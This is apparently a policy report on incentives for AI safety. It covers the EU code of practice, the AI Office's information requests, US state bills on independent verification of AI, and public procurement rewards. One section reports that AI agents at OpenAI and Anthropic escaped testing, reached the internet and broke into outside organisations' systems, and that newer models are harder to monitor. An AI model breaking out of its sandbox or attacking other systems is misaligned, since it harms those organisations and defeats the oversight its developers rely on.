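Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce has rules of procedure and a list of members, and it is the closest thing to membership that the code offers.

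Signing the code does not make a company a member of an industry body like INPO or the chemical manufacturers' association. The regulator runs the taskforce's meetings, and the Commission does not describe the taskforce as having any role in inspecting companies or judging whether they have kept their promises. Signing also does not give a company peers who examine its work and tell its chief executive what is wrong.

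The taskforce may still be valuable to its members. Much of the code is open to interpretation, such as what counts as an adequate risk assessment. Members can discuss these questions with the AI Office, argue for their own interpretation, and learn the regulator's early. Meta, which did not sign the code, has to interpret it without these discussions. The Commission does not formally promise this access, but it could matter more to a large developer than reduced paperwork.

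### Whether companies shaped their own reward

Model developers took part in drawing up the code, and the EU now rewards them for signing it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained in 2025 that large developers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups and had used it to weaken the text.

The usual reply is that companies neither wrote nor approved the code. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to decide whether it was adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that on 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

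This approval is a real safeguard, but the Commission had its own reasons to approve the code. Its AI Office had organised the drafting, and the duties took effect the day after the opinion. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, providers would have had legal duties but no agreed way to meet them. The NRC was freer to reject the nuclear industry's maintenance standard because it had time to write its own rule. Adequacy also depends on whether the code covers the Act's duties, and a code can cover them all and still be more lenient than its critics would like.

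Meta and xAI objected to the code, which is evidence that the industry didn't simply get what it wanted, although other large developers found the same text acceptable. Companies probably influenced the code without controlling it, and the public record doesn't show how much their lobbying contributed to any particular change.

Signatories may have more influence over the next version of the code. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each update. If an update asks for much more, companies can decline to sign, and the Commission would lose some of the information and cooperation it now gets. The EPA had the same difficulty attracting members to Performance Track. To make the code stricter without losing signatories, the Commission would need to make things harder for companies that don't sign or increase the reward for signing.

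### The first information requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's notice to companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office called its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice. It said it might use formal powers if dialogue was not enough. These powers include demanding information, testing models, ordering a company to reduce a risk and taking a model off the market.

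The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. An article on the legal site Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August. The later date was a Saturday, and Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so 29 August is probably when the public learned of them.

The requests fell into two sets. One covered safety and security, including how companies use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The other covered how companies comply with copyright law and the requirement to summarize their training data. Mondaq's article gives a figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright set alone, which seems to be a misreading of the total. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an AFP report, gives more than 30 for both sets together. In October, Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies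 in the safety set and about 20 in the copyright set, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Signing the code did not spare companies from the Commission's safety requests. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions. The Commission apparently chose them because their models were the most advanced, a criterion only a few companies in the world would meet. The Commission didn't break its promise by questioning signatories, since it had offered to focus on adherence to the code and never to exempt them from questions. A regulator checking whether signatories follow the code would be expected to ask about outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

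The copyright requests are better evidence that companies benefit from cooperating. According to Mondaq's article, the requests went to companies that had not published a training-data summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office, and signatories are probably more likely to do so. But the Commission seems to have chosen companies on these two criteria, whether or not they had signed the code.

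These companies also appeared to be neglecting a legal duty. The Act requires every provider to publish the summary, and the Commission published the template for it separately from the code. Any regulator would start with companies that had failed to publish a required document and did not answer informal approaches. The copyright requests would probably have been much the same without the code.

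A proper test would compare how many requests signatories and similar non-signatories received, and how demanding those requests were. Outsiders can't do this because the Commission has not published the list of recipients. Even with the list, the comparison would be difficult because most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed, so signatories would attract a lot of attention however well the Commission treated them.

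The secrecy also weakens the reward for signing. Christoph argued in May 2026 that if the AI Office visibly treated non-signatories more strictly, companies such as Meta would have a tangible reason to sign. Meta knows what the AI Office has asked of it, but neither Meta nor a smaller developer deciding whether to sign can see whether the office treated Google more leniently.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

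In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two signatories broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into the systems of three organisations.

The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October, according to Bloomberg. On 6 November it sent them more specific questions, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She said this was partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

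The Commission promised signatories more trust because they are open about what they do, and her complaint bears on that reason. A regulator that learns of a serious incident from a newspaper has good reason to ask more questions, even if the company hid nothing because it didn't know either.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the latest models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek (*L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026).

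On 4 December, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position.

Earlier cooperation doesn't seem to have made much difference. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer. A Commission spokesperson praised OpenAI's transparency at the time, but by December the two companies were in the same position. OpenAI's incident may have been more serious, however. ECO describes more than 700 agents joining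 to attack Hugging Face, and the Commission could hardly ignore that attack because of an offer OpenAI had made two months earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also attracted more public attention than some companies that did not sign the whole code. In October, Virkkunen told the Commission's panel of scientific experts about incidents in which agents escaped control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The only known follow-up questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The seriousness of their incidents is a likelier explanation than any penalty for signing, and Meta may have received questions that the Commission has not disclosed. Still, there is no known case so far of a non-signatory having a visibly harder time.

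In an open letter summarised by Uuk, a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for full enforcement of both the Act and the code, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example by verifying safety test results. If the EU did this, the Commission would have its own evidence about signatories and less reason to reward them for being open.

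The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules to testing itself, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives some support to a broad reading, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

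Signing the code could make it harder for a company to win the argument that the Act doesn't cover its tests. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A signatory that made this argument would have to explain why it had promised to manage risks at that stage. Meta would not, because it made no such promise. A court might still find the promise irrelevant, since the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act.

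The Act lets a provider offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case without a fine. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, it will have to decide how much credit to give a company for having followed the code before an incident. A large fine for a company that had followed the code carefully would strongly support Meta's decision not to sign. If the Commission instead accepted adherence as a reason for a lower fine or a quick settlement, other companies would see for the first time how signing can benefit them.

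## American plans to reward private verification of AI with legal protection

Several American plans offer AI developers protection in lawsuits, whereas companies that sign the EU code hope for a more trusting regulator. A private body approved by the state, usually called an independent verification organization (IVO), would check a developer's AI system. If the system later injured someone, the developer could rely on the check in court, making it harder for the injured person to win.

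California took up this idea in 2025 but later dropped most of it. The first version of its bill, SB 813, would have given certified systems near immunity. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 only lets a court take an audit into account. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would offer much stronger protection, but neither had left committee by late spring 2026. The AI industry has also proposed its own bodies, but these cannot protect their members in court unless a legislature gives them that power.

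### One lawsuit under three sets of rules

California law makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, explains that this liability compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to be careful. The person suing normally has to prove the lack of care.

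Suppose a company sells an app that controls home heating. A temperature sensor breaks, the app keeps the boiler running, and the house burns down. The homeowner loses $400,000 and sues. Her expert testifies that careful developers test such apps with broken sensors and that this company never did.

Under the ordinary rules, she wins if the jury thinks it more likely than not that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the fire. If an outside body had checked the app, the company can tell the jury, which decides how much that matters.

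In May 2025 SB 813 contained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court assumes a firm was careful unless the other side proves otherwise. The presumption would have applied if the app held a certificate at the time of the fire. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the owner could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Her expert's testimony would probably have been enough, and the trial would then have continued much as if there were no presumption.

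This version was weaker than it sounds, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove it. It would mostly have blocked lawsuits by people with little evidence, including some with good claims who couldn't afford an expert or didn't yet have access to the company's test records.

Ohio's bill is much harsher on the owner. If an IVO had verified the app for fire risk, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the court presume that the company is not liable at all. To rebut this, she would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. She would also have to prove one of six kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the IVO or hiding a newly discovered risk from it, and that it led to the fire.

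Failing to test for a broken sensor is ordinary carelessness, which isn't one of the six. She would lose even if the jury was certain the company had been careless. She might win if the company had promised the IVO to run such tests, or if she found emails showing that it had learned of the sensor problem after verification and kept quiet.

Ohio's presumption against liability may also reach further by helping against product defect claims. A presumption of care would not help much there, because courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it took care.

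### How California's protection disappeared

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed an affirmative defence. Under the March 2025 text, a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would have approved the private certifiers, which the bill then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised companies to include certification in their legal defence and insurance plans.

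The Judiciary Committee's staff thought this went much too far. They gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because it could lose its protection only if someone showed that it had meant to cause harm.

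The staff also worried about the certifiers. Developers would choose their certifier, so a certifier could win business by setting weaker requirements. Each certifier would audit its own independence and report the result to the attorney general, who would have no power to change a certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

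A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill. They argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while remaining accountable to government. They thought the bill would give AI companies an incentive to meet those standards.

The two sides disagreed about how much the state would give up by limiting lawsuits against verified developers. If injured people can rarely prove that an AI developer was careless, the threat of a lawsuit does little for safety now, and exchanging some of that threat for regular outside checks could be worthwhile. If the threat is strong, the state would lose a lot. Either way, the checks have to be good, and the faults that American hospital accreditors missed show that outside checks can fail.

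Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, argued that the bill was unnecessary. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a developer that met a good certifier's standard could say so at trial. The group also argued that injured people should not lose their rights because of a poor standard.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with the rebuttable presumption. The presumption covered only developers, so the change also removed protection from companies that use other people's AI. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0, but the Appropriations Committee had concerns about the cost to the courts and the attorney general. It held the bill on 23 May, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

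The bill returned in January 2026 without the presumption. The version summarised in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) would have set up a state commission to approve certifiers, by then called IVOs, but offered developers no protection in court. The analysis still includes the old warning about court costs, apparently by mistake. TechNet, a technology trade group that had also opposed the 2025 bill, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

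The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7. In the Assembly, McNerney agreed to add a sentence providing that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a hearing on 1 July, lists this addition among changes that respond to comments from interested groups.

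The legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer creates a commission. It gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, and keeps the sentence about lawsuits.

### What the new law gives an audited developer

The presumption was dropped, so the owner of the burnt house would have to prove the same things whether or not anyone had audited the app. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm article on Mondaq, calls the exact meaning of the new sentence unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025 that courts could already do this. If so, the sentence adds almost nothing.

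An audit could also hurt a developer. If the auditor had reported that nobody had tested the app with broken sensors, and the company had done nothing about it, the owner would want the jury to see that report. The sentence makes the fact of an audit relevant without specifying which side it should help.

It is also unclear which audits count. The sentence covers an audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter". Earlier drafts required the commission to write and publish such standards, but the final law mainly requires the agency to set criteria for which auditors may call themselves IVOs. The agency must consider existing standards when setting them, and perhaps those are the standards meant. The sentence doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a developer may get whatever benefit there is by hiring an ordinary auditor.

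The law does not penalise developers for staying out. It does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and a company is not liable merely because it did not meet one of the standards.

The remaining reward is reputation. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verification gives companies "a credible way to show" that their safeguards work. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. But the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse any AI system, and an IVO's annual report needs to cover only its methods, funding and governance. The 2025 version would have required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments, so buyers will learn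 less from the state about what IVOs find than they would have under that version.

The final law addresses some of the conflicts of interest that worried the committee's staff. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't have any control over the IVO's conclusions. The agency must also set procedures for suspending IVOs that mislead it or lose their independence. A developer that dislikes one IVO's verdict can still hire another, as hospitals can with accreditors.

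Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only those on the register may audit AI systems for compliance with Californian law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", but the two laws still allow companies to assess their own AI systems.

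OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The alliance said California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being written.

### From a reward to a requirement

California may not rely on persuasion for long. Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites attempts to make bioweapons with AI and AI agents that hacked other companies. It brings forward the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also asked state officials to advise, by 16 November, on whether the largest developers should have to:

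- let IVOs work inside their laboratories and carry out regular audits
- have the safety documents they already file independently verified
- build a "kill switch" for their most advanced models, which an IVO would keep testing

If California adopts these ideas, an IVO's check will become a legal duty, and the state will no longer need to attract developers with a reward. California has already taken this step for companion chatbots. According to a law firm article on Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), on 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of these chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits.

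Other lawmakers have also tried to make verification compulsory. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, which would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to have a federally licensed IVO check their compliance twice a year, and the licensing office could refer problems to the attorney general. The California Assembly committee's summary of the draft mentions no protection in lawsuits for developers that pass.

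The federal FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. In his order of 18 September, Newsom still criticised Congress for inaction, so developers could not yet rely on either federal proposal in court.

Some developers now say they want binding rules. In 2024 Anthropic argued for building up outside testing gradually, by trial and error. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared powerful AI to aircraft and wrote that independent testing should be mandatory for the most advanced models, with the government able to block the release of any that failed. Under such a rule, a developer whose model passed would get permission to sell it, which is worth far more than a presumption in its favor in court.

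### Ohio, Minnesota, Virginia and Connecticut

The strongest legal rewards are in bills that have not passed. The table sets them beside the three main versions of SB 813.

| Text | Latest known status | What a checked system gets in court | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Replaced | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Held in committee | Presumption of reasonable care, for developers only | Evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption |
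| SB 813, as signed | Law | An audit is relevant to the case | Carelessness, as in any other case |
| Ohio HB 628 | In House committee, May 2026 | Presumption against liability | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | In Senate committee, June 2026 | Presumption against liability | Not stated |

Ohio calls its protection a rebuttable presumption, as California did in May 2025, but in practice it is closer to the complete defence that the Californian committee rejected, because an injured person can't win by proving ordinary carelessness. It protects companies that use an AI system as well as those that develop it.

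The Ohio bill has safeguards that the first Californian text lacked. The protection covers only the risks that the IVO has a licence to check and did check. If an IVO verified the heating app only for privacy, its maker would not be protected after a fire. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a developer would lose its verification for failing to meet the IVO's requirements, refusing to cooperate with its monitoring, breaking the developer's own safety policies or ignoring an order to fix a problem.

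The attorney general would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused serious harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless it was in the public interest to give the IVO a chance to correct the problem. Other developers that had used the same IVO would then probably lose their protection against claims over later injuries, because the bill requires a licensed IVO to have verified the system at the time of the injury. Every client would therefore have a reason to want a strict IVO, much as INPO's members have a reason to want strict oversight because an accident at one plant hurts them all. The IVO would also have a strong reason to argue that its client's system was not to blame.

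IVOs in Ohio could change their requirements as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. This would let standards keep up with the technology, but a developer could benefit from weakened requirements for months before the state stepped in.

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified for the bill, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026). No opponents appeared at the three hearings the House held in March. California's chamber, by contrast, opposed SB 813 in 2025 and again in 2026 unless the author amended it. The Ohio bill's strong protection may be one reason for the difference, although the two chambers may also see their states' AI industries differently.

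Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) copies most of this. It would have the state's commerce commissioner license the IVOs, and it uses the same three conditions for the presumption, but it doesn't say how an injured person could rebut the presumption. Courts would have to fall back on their general rules about presumptions, so the protection might be much weaker than Ohio's. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on 23 March 2026, and track.mn's *SF4636 (Legislative Session 94 (2025-2026))* (2026) shows no action after that. A Minnesota House committee put a matching bill aside after hearing from Fathom, which also testified in Ohio.

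Two other states have enacted something more cautious. Virginia ordered a study, which does not itself change the legal position of a developer who is sued. Connecticut set up a pilot programme under its law SB 5. A legislature can use a pilot to learn whether outside checks catch dangerous faults, then decide what effect passing them should have in court. That order seems more sensible than the approach in Ohio and Minnesota, which would promise legal protection before any IVO had done any work.

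TechNet cited Ohio and Connecticut when it told California lawmakers that companies could face conflicting sets of best practices. Legal protection would also vary by state. A certificate that protects a developer in Ohio would not bind a court in California, so a company that sells its system nationwide would still face ordinary lawsuits in most of the country.

### The industry's own bodies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' organisation. The industry has also planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires them to belong to such a body. AI companies can set up an organisation, write its rules and pay for it without anyone's permission, but they can't bar non-members from selling AI. Until Congress or a state legislature acts, joining can bring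 a company only the body's advice and good name, and whatever customers choose to offer, such as a preference for suppliers with a verification mark.

The Trump administration has encouraged the industry to regulate itself. At the end of September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation in preference to government oversight. The White House Accord of 29 September has no legal force, so taking part can't give a company a presumption in court or relieve it of any duty under state law. It might earn a company some goodwill from the administration, but that is hard to measure and a later president need not honour it.

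INPO has worked for decades with no law requiring anyone to join, but it has had the support of insurers and the NRC. The AI bodies do not yet have similar support.

### Whether the largest labs could shut out rivals

The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has objected that bodies of this kind let the largest labs shut out their rivals. The companies that pay most of a body's budget could write standards that match what they already do, or set the cost of joining so high that only they could easily afford it. If membership were compulsory, they could also influence who gets in.

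The backers of SB 813 answered part of this objection with a plan in which independent experts would set the standards and the government would decide who counts as independent. Ohio's bill likewise requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and bars members of the state's advisory council from working for AI companies or owning shares in them, except through funds. The objection therefore applies more strongly to bodies that the labs run themselves than to IVOs.

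TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that standards written without industry could be impractical. The final version of SB 813 compromises by requiring the agency to set up working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and allows it to consult start-ups.

Legal protection for verified developers could favour large companies even if the verifier is fully independent, because the protection is worth more to them. In an invented example, an audit costs any developer $3 million a year, and verification halves what the developer expects to pay in claims. A large lab that expects to pay $50 million saves $25 million, far more than the audit costs. A small developer that expects to pay $1 million saves only $500,000, so it doesn't seek verification. Customers might then see that only large labs are verified and wrongly conclude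 that the small developer is less safe.

Legislators can reduce this effect. Ohio's bill allows IVOs that specialise in one part of the market, which might offer small firms a cheaper check. Illinois exempts smaller companies from its audit requirement. Under all the state bills that offer a presumption, an unverified company can still sell its product and defend itself in court under the ordinary rules.

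FINRA is the harder case because brokers have no such alternative. Compulsory membership stops firms from staying out and letting others pay, but it also means that the body decides whether a firm can exist when it admits or expels it. That is why the court in the Alpine case would not let FINRA expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision. The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules, so FINRA's members can't simply write rules that suit them.

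An AI body modeled on FINRA would need at least as much outside control. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so a few large ones would struggle to run it for their own benefit. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they would probably supply most of the body's money and expertise. Congress would also have to choose an agency to oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA, with enough technical staff to tell whether a rule makes AI safer or only burdens a competitor.

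FINRA membership also gives brokers less protection than Ohio would give AI companies. It allows brokers to do business, but it doesn't create a presumption that they treated a customer properly. If Congress copied FINRA, it could require AI developers to join a private body without changing the rights of people their systems injure.

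## Government purchasing as a reward for AI companies

South Korea comes closest to using public purchasing to reward AI companies for safety. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives purchasing priority to some AI systems that have passed an outside check. Since July it has also favoured products certified as using AI, but that certificate is not evidence of safety. The EU and the United States have no general rule that favours an AI supplier for joining an industry body or signing a code. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that such a rule might be worth less than it appeared, because a government can shut out a supplier for reasons unrelated to safety.

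### How a purchase can reward a supplier

A procurement condition excludes suppliers that don't meet it before the buyer compares bids. It gives the remaining bidders no advantage over one another, so the reward shrinks as more firms qualify.

A procurement preference lets everyone bid but adds points for some. Suppose a city scores price out of 40, giving the cheapest bid all 40 points and any other bid 40 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. Two firms offer the same quality. One bids €1,000,000, and the other has a certificate worth 2 extra points. The certified firm draws level at the price p where

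40 × (1,000,000 ÷ p) + 2 = 40

which gives p of about €1,053,000. It can charge about 5% more than its rival and still win. On a contract of €100,000 the same certificate is worth only about €5,000, so firms that bid for large contracts have much more reason to get one.

A buyer can also write a supplier's promise into the contract. A company that has signed the EU code of practice can withdraw its signature at any time, but if its contract with a hospital commits it to the code's safety measures, dropping them would be a breach. The hospital could then demand that the company resume them, or end the contract. The buyer can enforce the promise this way even if it earned the company no points when it bid.

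### South Korea's two kinds of preference

South Korea's AI law defines "high-impact AI" as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including health care, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and school assessment (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation, 2025). Developers should try to have such systems inspected and certified in advance. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, users "should prioritise" certified systems under Article 30, but the law does not explicitly require them to use one.

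Article 35 adds a second priority. Companies must try to assess how a high-impact system could affect people's fundamental rights. Products meant for government use get priority if they have undergone this assessment, according to Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm. Because the duty to assess falls on the company, a supplier might earn the priority without an outside check.

Among the four jurisdictions examined here, these two articles come closest to a purchasing reward for AI safety. They reward product certification rather than membership of an industry body, and they set no number of points for it. An official who considers a certified system first and then buys a cheaper uncertified one has arguably obeyed the law.

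Since 21 July 2026, an amended Article 16 has required state bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행*, a report in the Korean daily newspaper 경향신문, describes a new certificate confirming that a product uses AI. Certificate holders face easier entry requirements for contracts that the state signs with many suppliers at once, and they get bonus points when officials screen bidders for fixed-price contracts.

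An industry association may decide who gets this certificate. The draft decree of May 2026 gave the job to the Korean AI promotion association, a body recognised in the AI law, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The government approved a revised decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). In the newspaper account a week later, the science minister does the confirming. The two accounts could both be right if the minister has the power and the association does the work, but the final arrangement is unclear. The draft tied the reward to the confirmation, not to association membership. Shin & Kim expected the confirmation to work as a core requirement of public purchasing, which would make it a condition in practice.

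The South Korean state buys about 225 trillion won of goods and services a year. In February its procurement agency published a plan to help the AI industry grow by being the first customer for Korean AI products. 이 reports in *조달청, AI 산업 육성을 위해 공공조달 전반에 AI 대전환* that the plan let AI products join the state's online shop without showing a record of past deliveries, and reduced the paperwork. It also promised specialist reviewers to check that products sold as AI really are AI.

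Waiving the delivery record helps young companies that don't have one, but it also removes some evidence that a product works. The Korean certificate could therefore bring less-tested products into government offices. *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, reports a warning to companies not to focus only on getting the certificate and entering bids. AI products keep changing after delivery as their data and models change, so the contract should specify who is responsible for updates, performance and security incidents.

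### Japan, the European Union and the United States

Japan's Digital Agency issued its guideline for buying and using generative AI in May 2025. It has each ministry appoint a chief AI officer and gives officials checklists for choosing a supplier and drafting the contract. The obvious candidate for a purchasing reward is participation in the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which grew out of Japan's G7 presidency. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD, which runs the framework, publishes the answers. Participation gives companies no claim on public contracts. A published report could help a bidder answer a ministry's questions about governance, but a bidder outside the framework could give the same answers directly. Whether participation earns a bidder any points would depend on how the ministry writes its tender.

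EU buyers can use model contract clauses for AI, which a group of public purchasers updated in March 2025. One version covers high-risk systems and a lighter one covers others. The clauses turn duties like those in the AI Act, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, into contract terms that the buyer can enforce. Using them is voluntary, and they are the same whether or not the supplier has signed the code of practice.

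The European Commission's promises to signatories of the code do not include public contracts. A tender that gave points for the signature alone would be open to challenge. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, the criteria for choosing a winner must relate to what the authority is buying, and an authority that asks for a label must accept equivalent proof. A city buying a chatbot could reasonably ask for the underlying model's safety documents, but it would find it harder to justify marking down a non-signatory with equally good documents.

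In April 2025, the White House budget office issued government-wide rules directing US agencies to encourage competition, avoid dependence on one supplier, protect government data and favour American AI. A December 2025 memo on large language models, which carries out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI", requires agencies to write into their contracts that the models will be truthful and ideologically neutral. These rules favour American products and set a condition about political content, but they give no advantage to developers that belong to a safety body.

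The Pentagon added its own condition in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A developer that forbids some lawful uses of its models because it considers them unsafe would have to change its policy to accept this provision.

### What two cybersecurity schemes achieved

Governments have more experience rewarding certificates in cybersecurity than in AI. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and defences against malicious software. A firm answers a questionnaire that an outside assessor reviews, and for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's computers. Since October 2014 central government has required these protections for contracts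 involving certain sensitive or personal information, though suppliers may show that they have equivalent ones.

The basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds a year, which most small suppliers can afford. Organisations obtain tens of thousands of certificates annually, but in the government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches, only about 3% of businesses said they followed the scheme. The contract condition has therefore brought in firms that sell to the state, while other firms have had much less reason to get certified.

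The British government's evaluation of the scheme, also from 2024, reported that organisations with the protections in place made 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. The protections probably help, since many attacks exploit the weaknesses they cover. But careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, so the figure may overstate the scheme's effect.

The American scheme began because contractors' promises about security had proved unreliable. From the end of 2017 the Defense Department required contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, and let them report their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant it hired later calculated minus 142. In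 March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims over its cybersecurity. The case shows that a government can enforce a declared commitment once it is in the contract, though the false score had stood for years before the settlement.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Firms at the first level, which hold the least sensitive information, still assess themselves. Many at the second must pass an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors check those at the third. CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become common in a phase starting a year later.

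In 2024 the department expected the scheme to cover about 220,000 firms, roughly a third of which would need an outside assessor. Only a few hundred had passed such an assessment when the condition took effect. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small firm a little over $100,000 in each three-year cycle, on top of the security measures themselves. A large contractor can spread this cost over many contracts, but a small machine shop with one defence customer may decide to stop doing defence work. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced breaches.

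Cyber Essentials can be cheap because engineers agree on a short list of protections and an assessor can quickly see whether a firm has them. No comparable list exists for advanced AI models. A government that required an AI safety certificate for contracts now would have to choose between a cheap check that proves little and an expensive one that only large developers could afford.

### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

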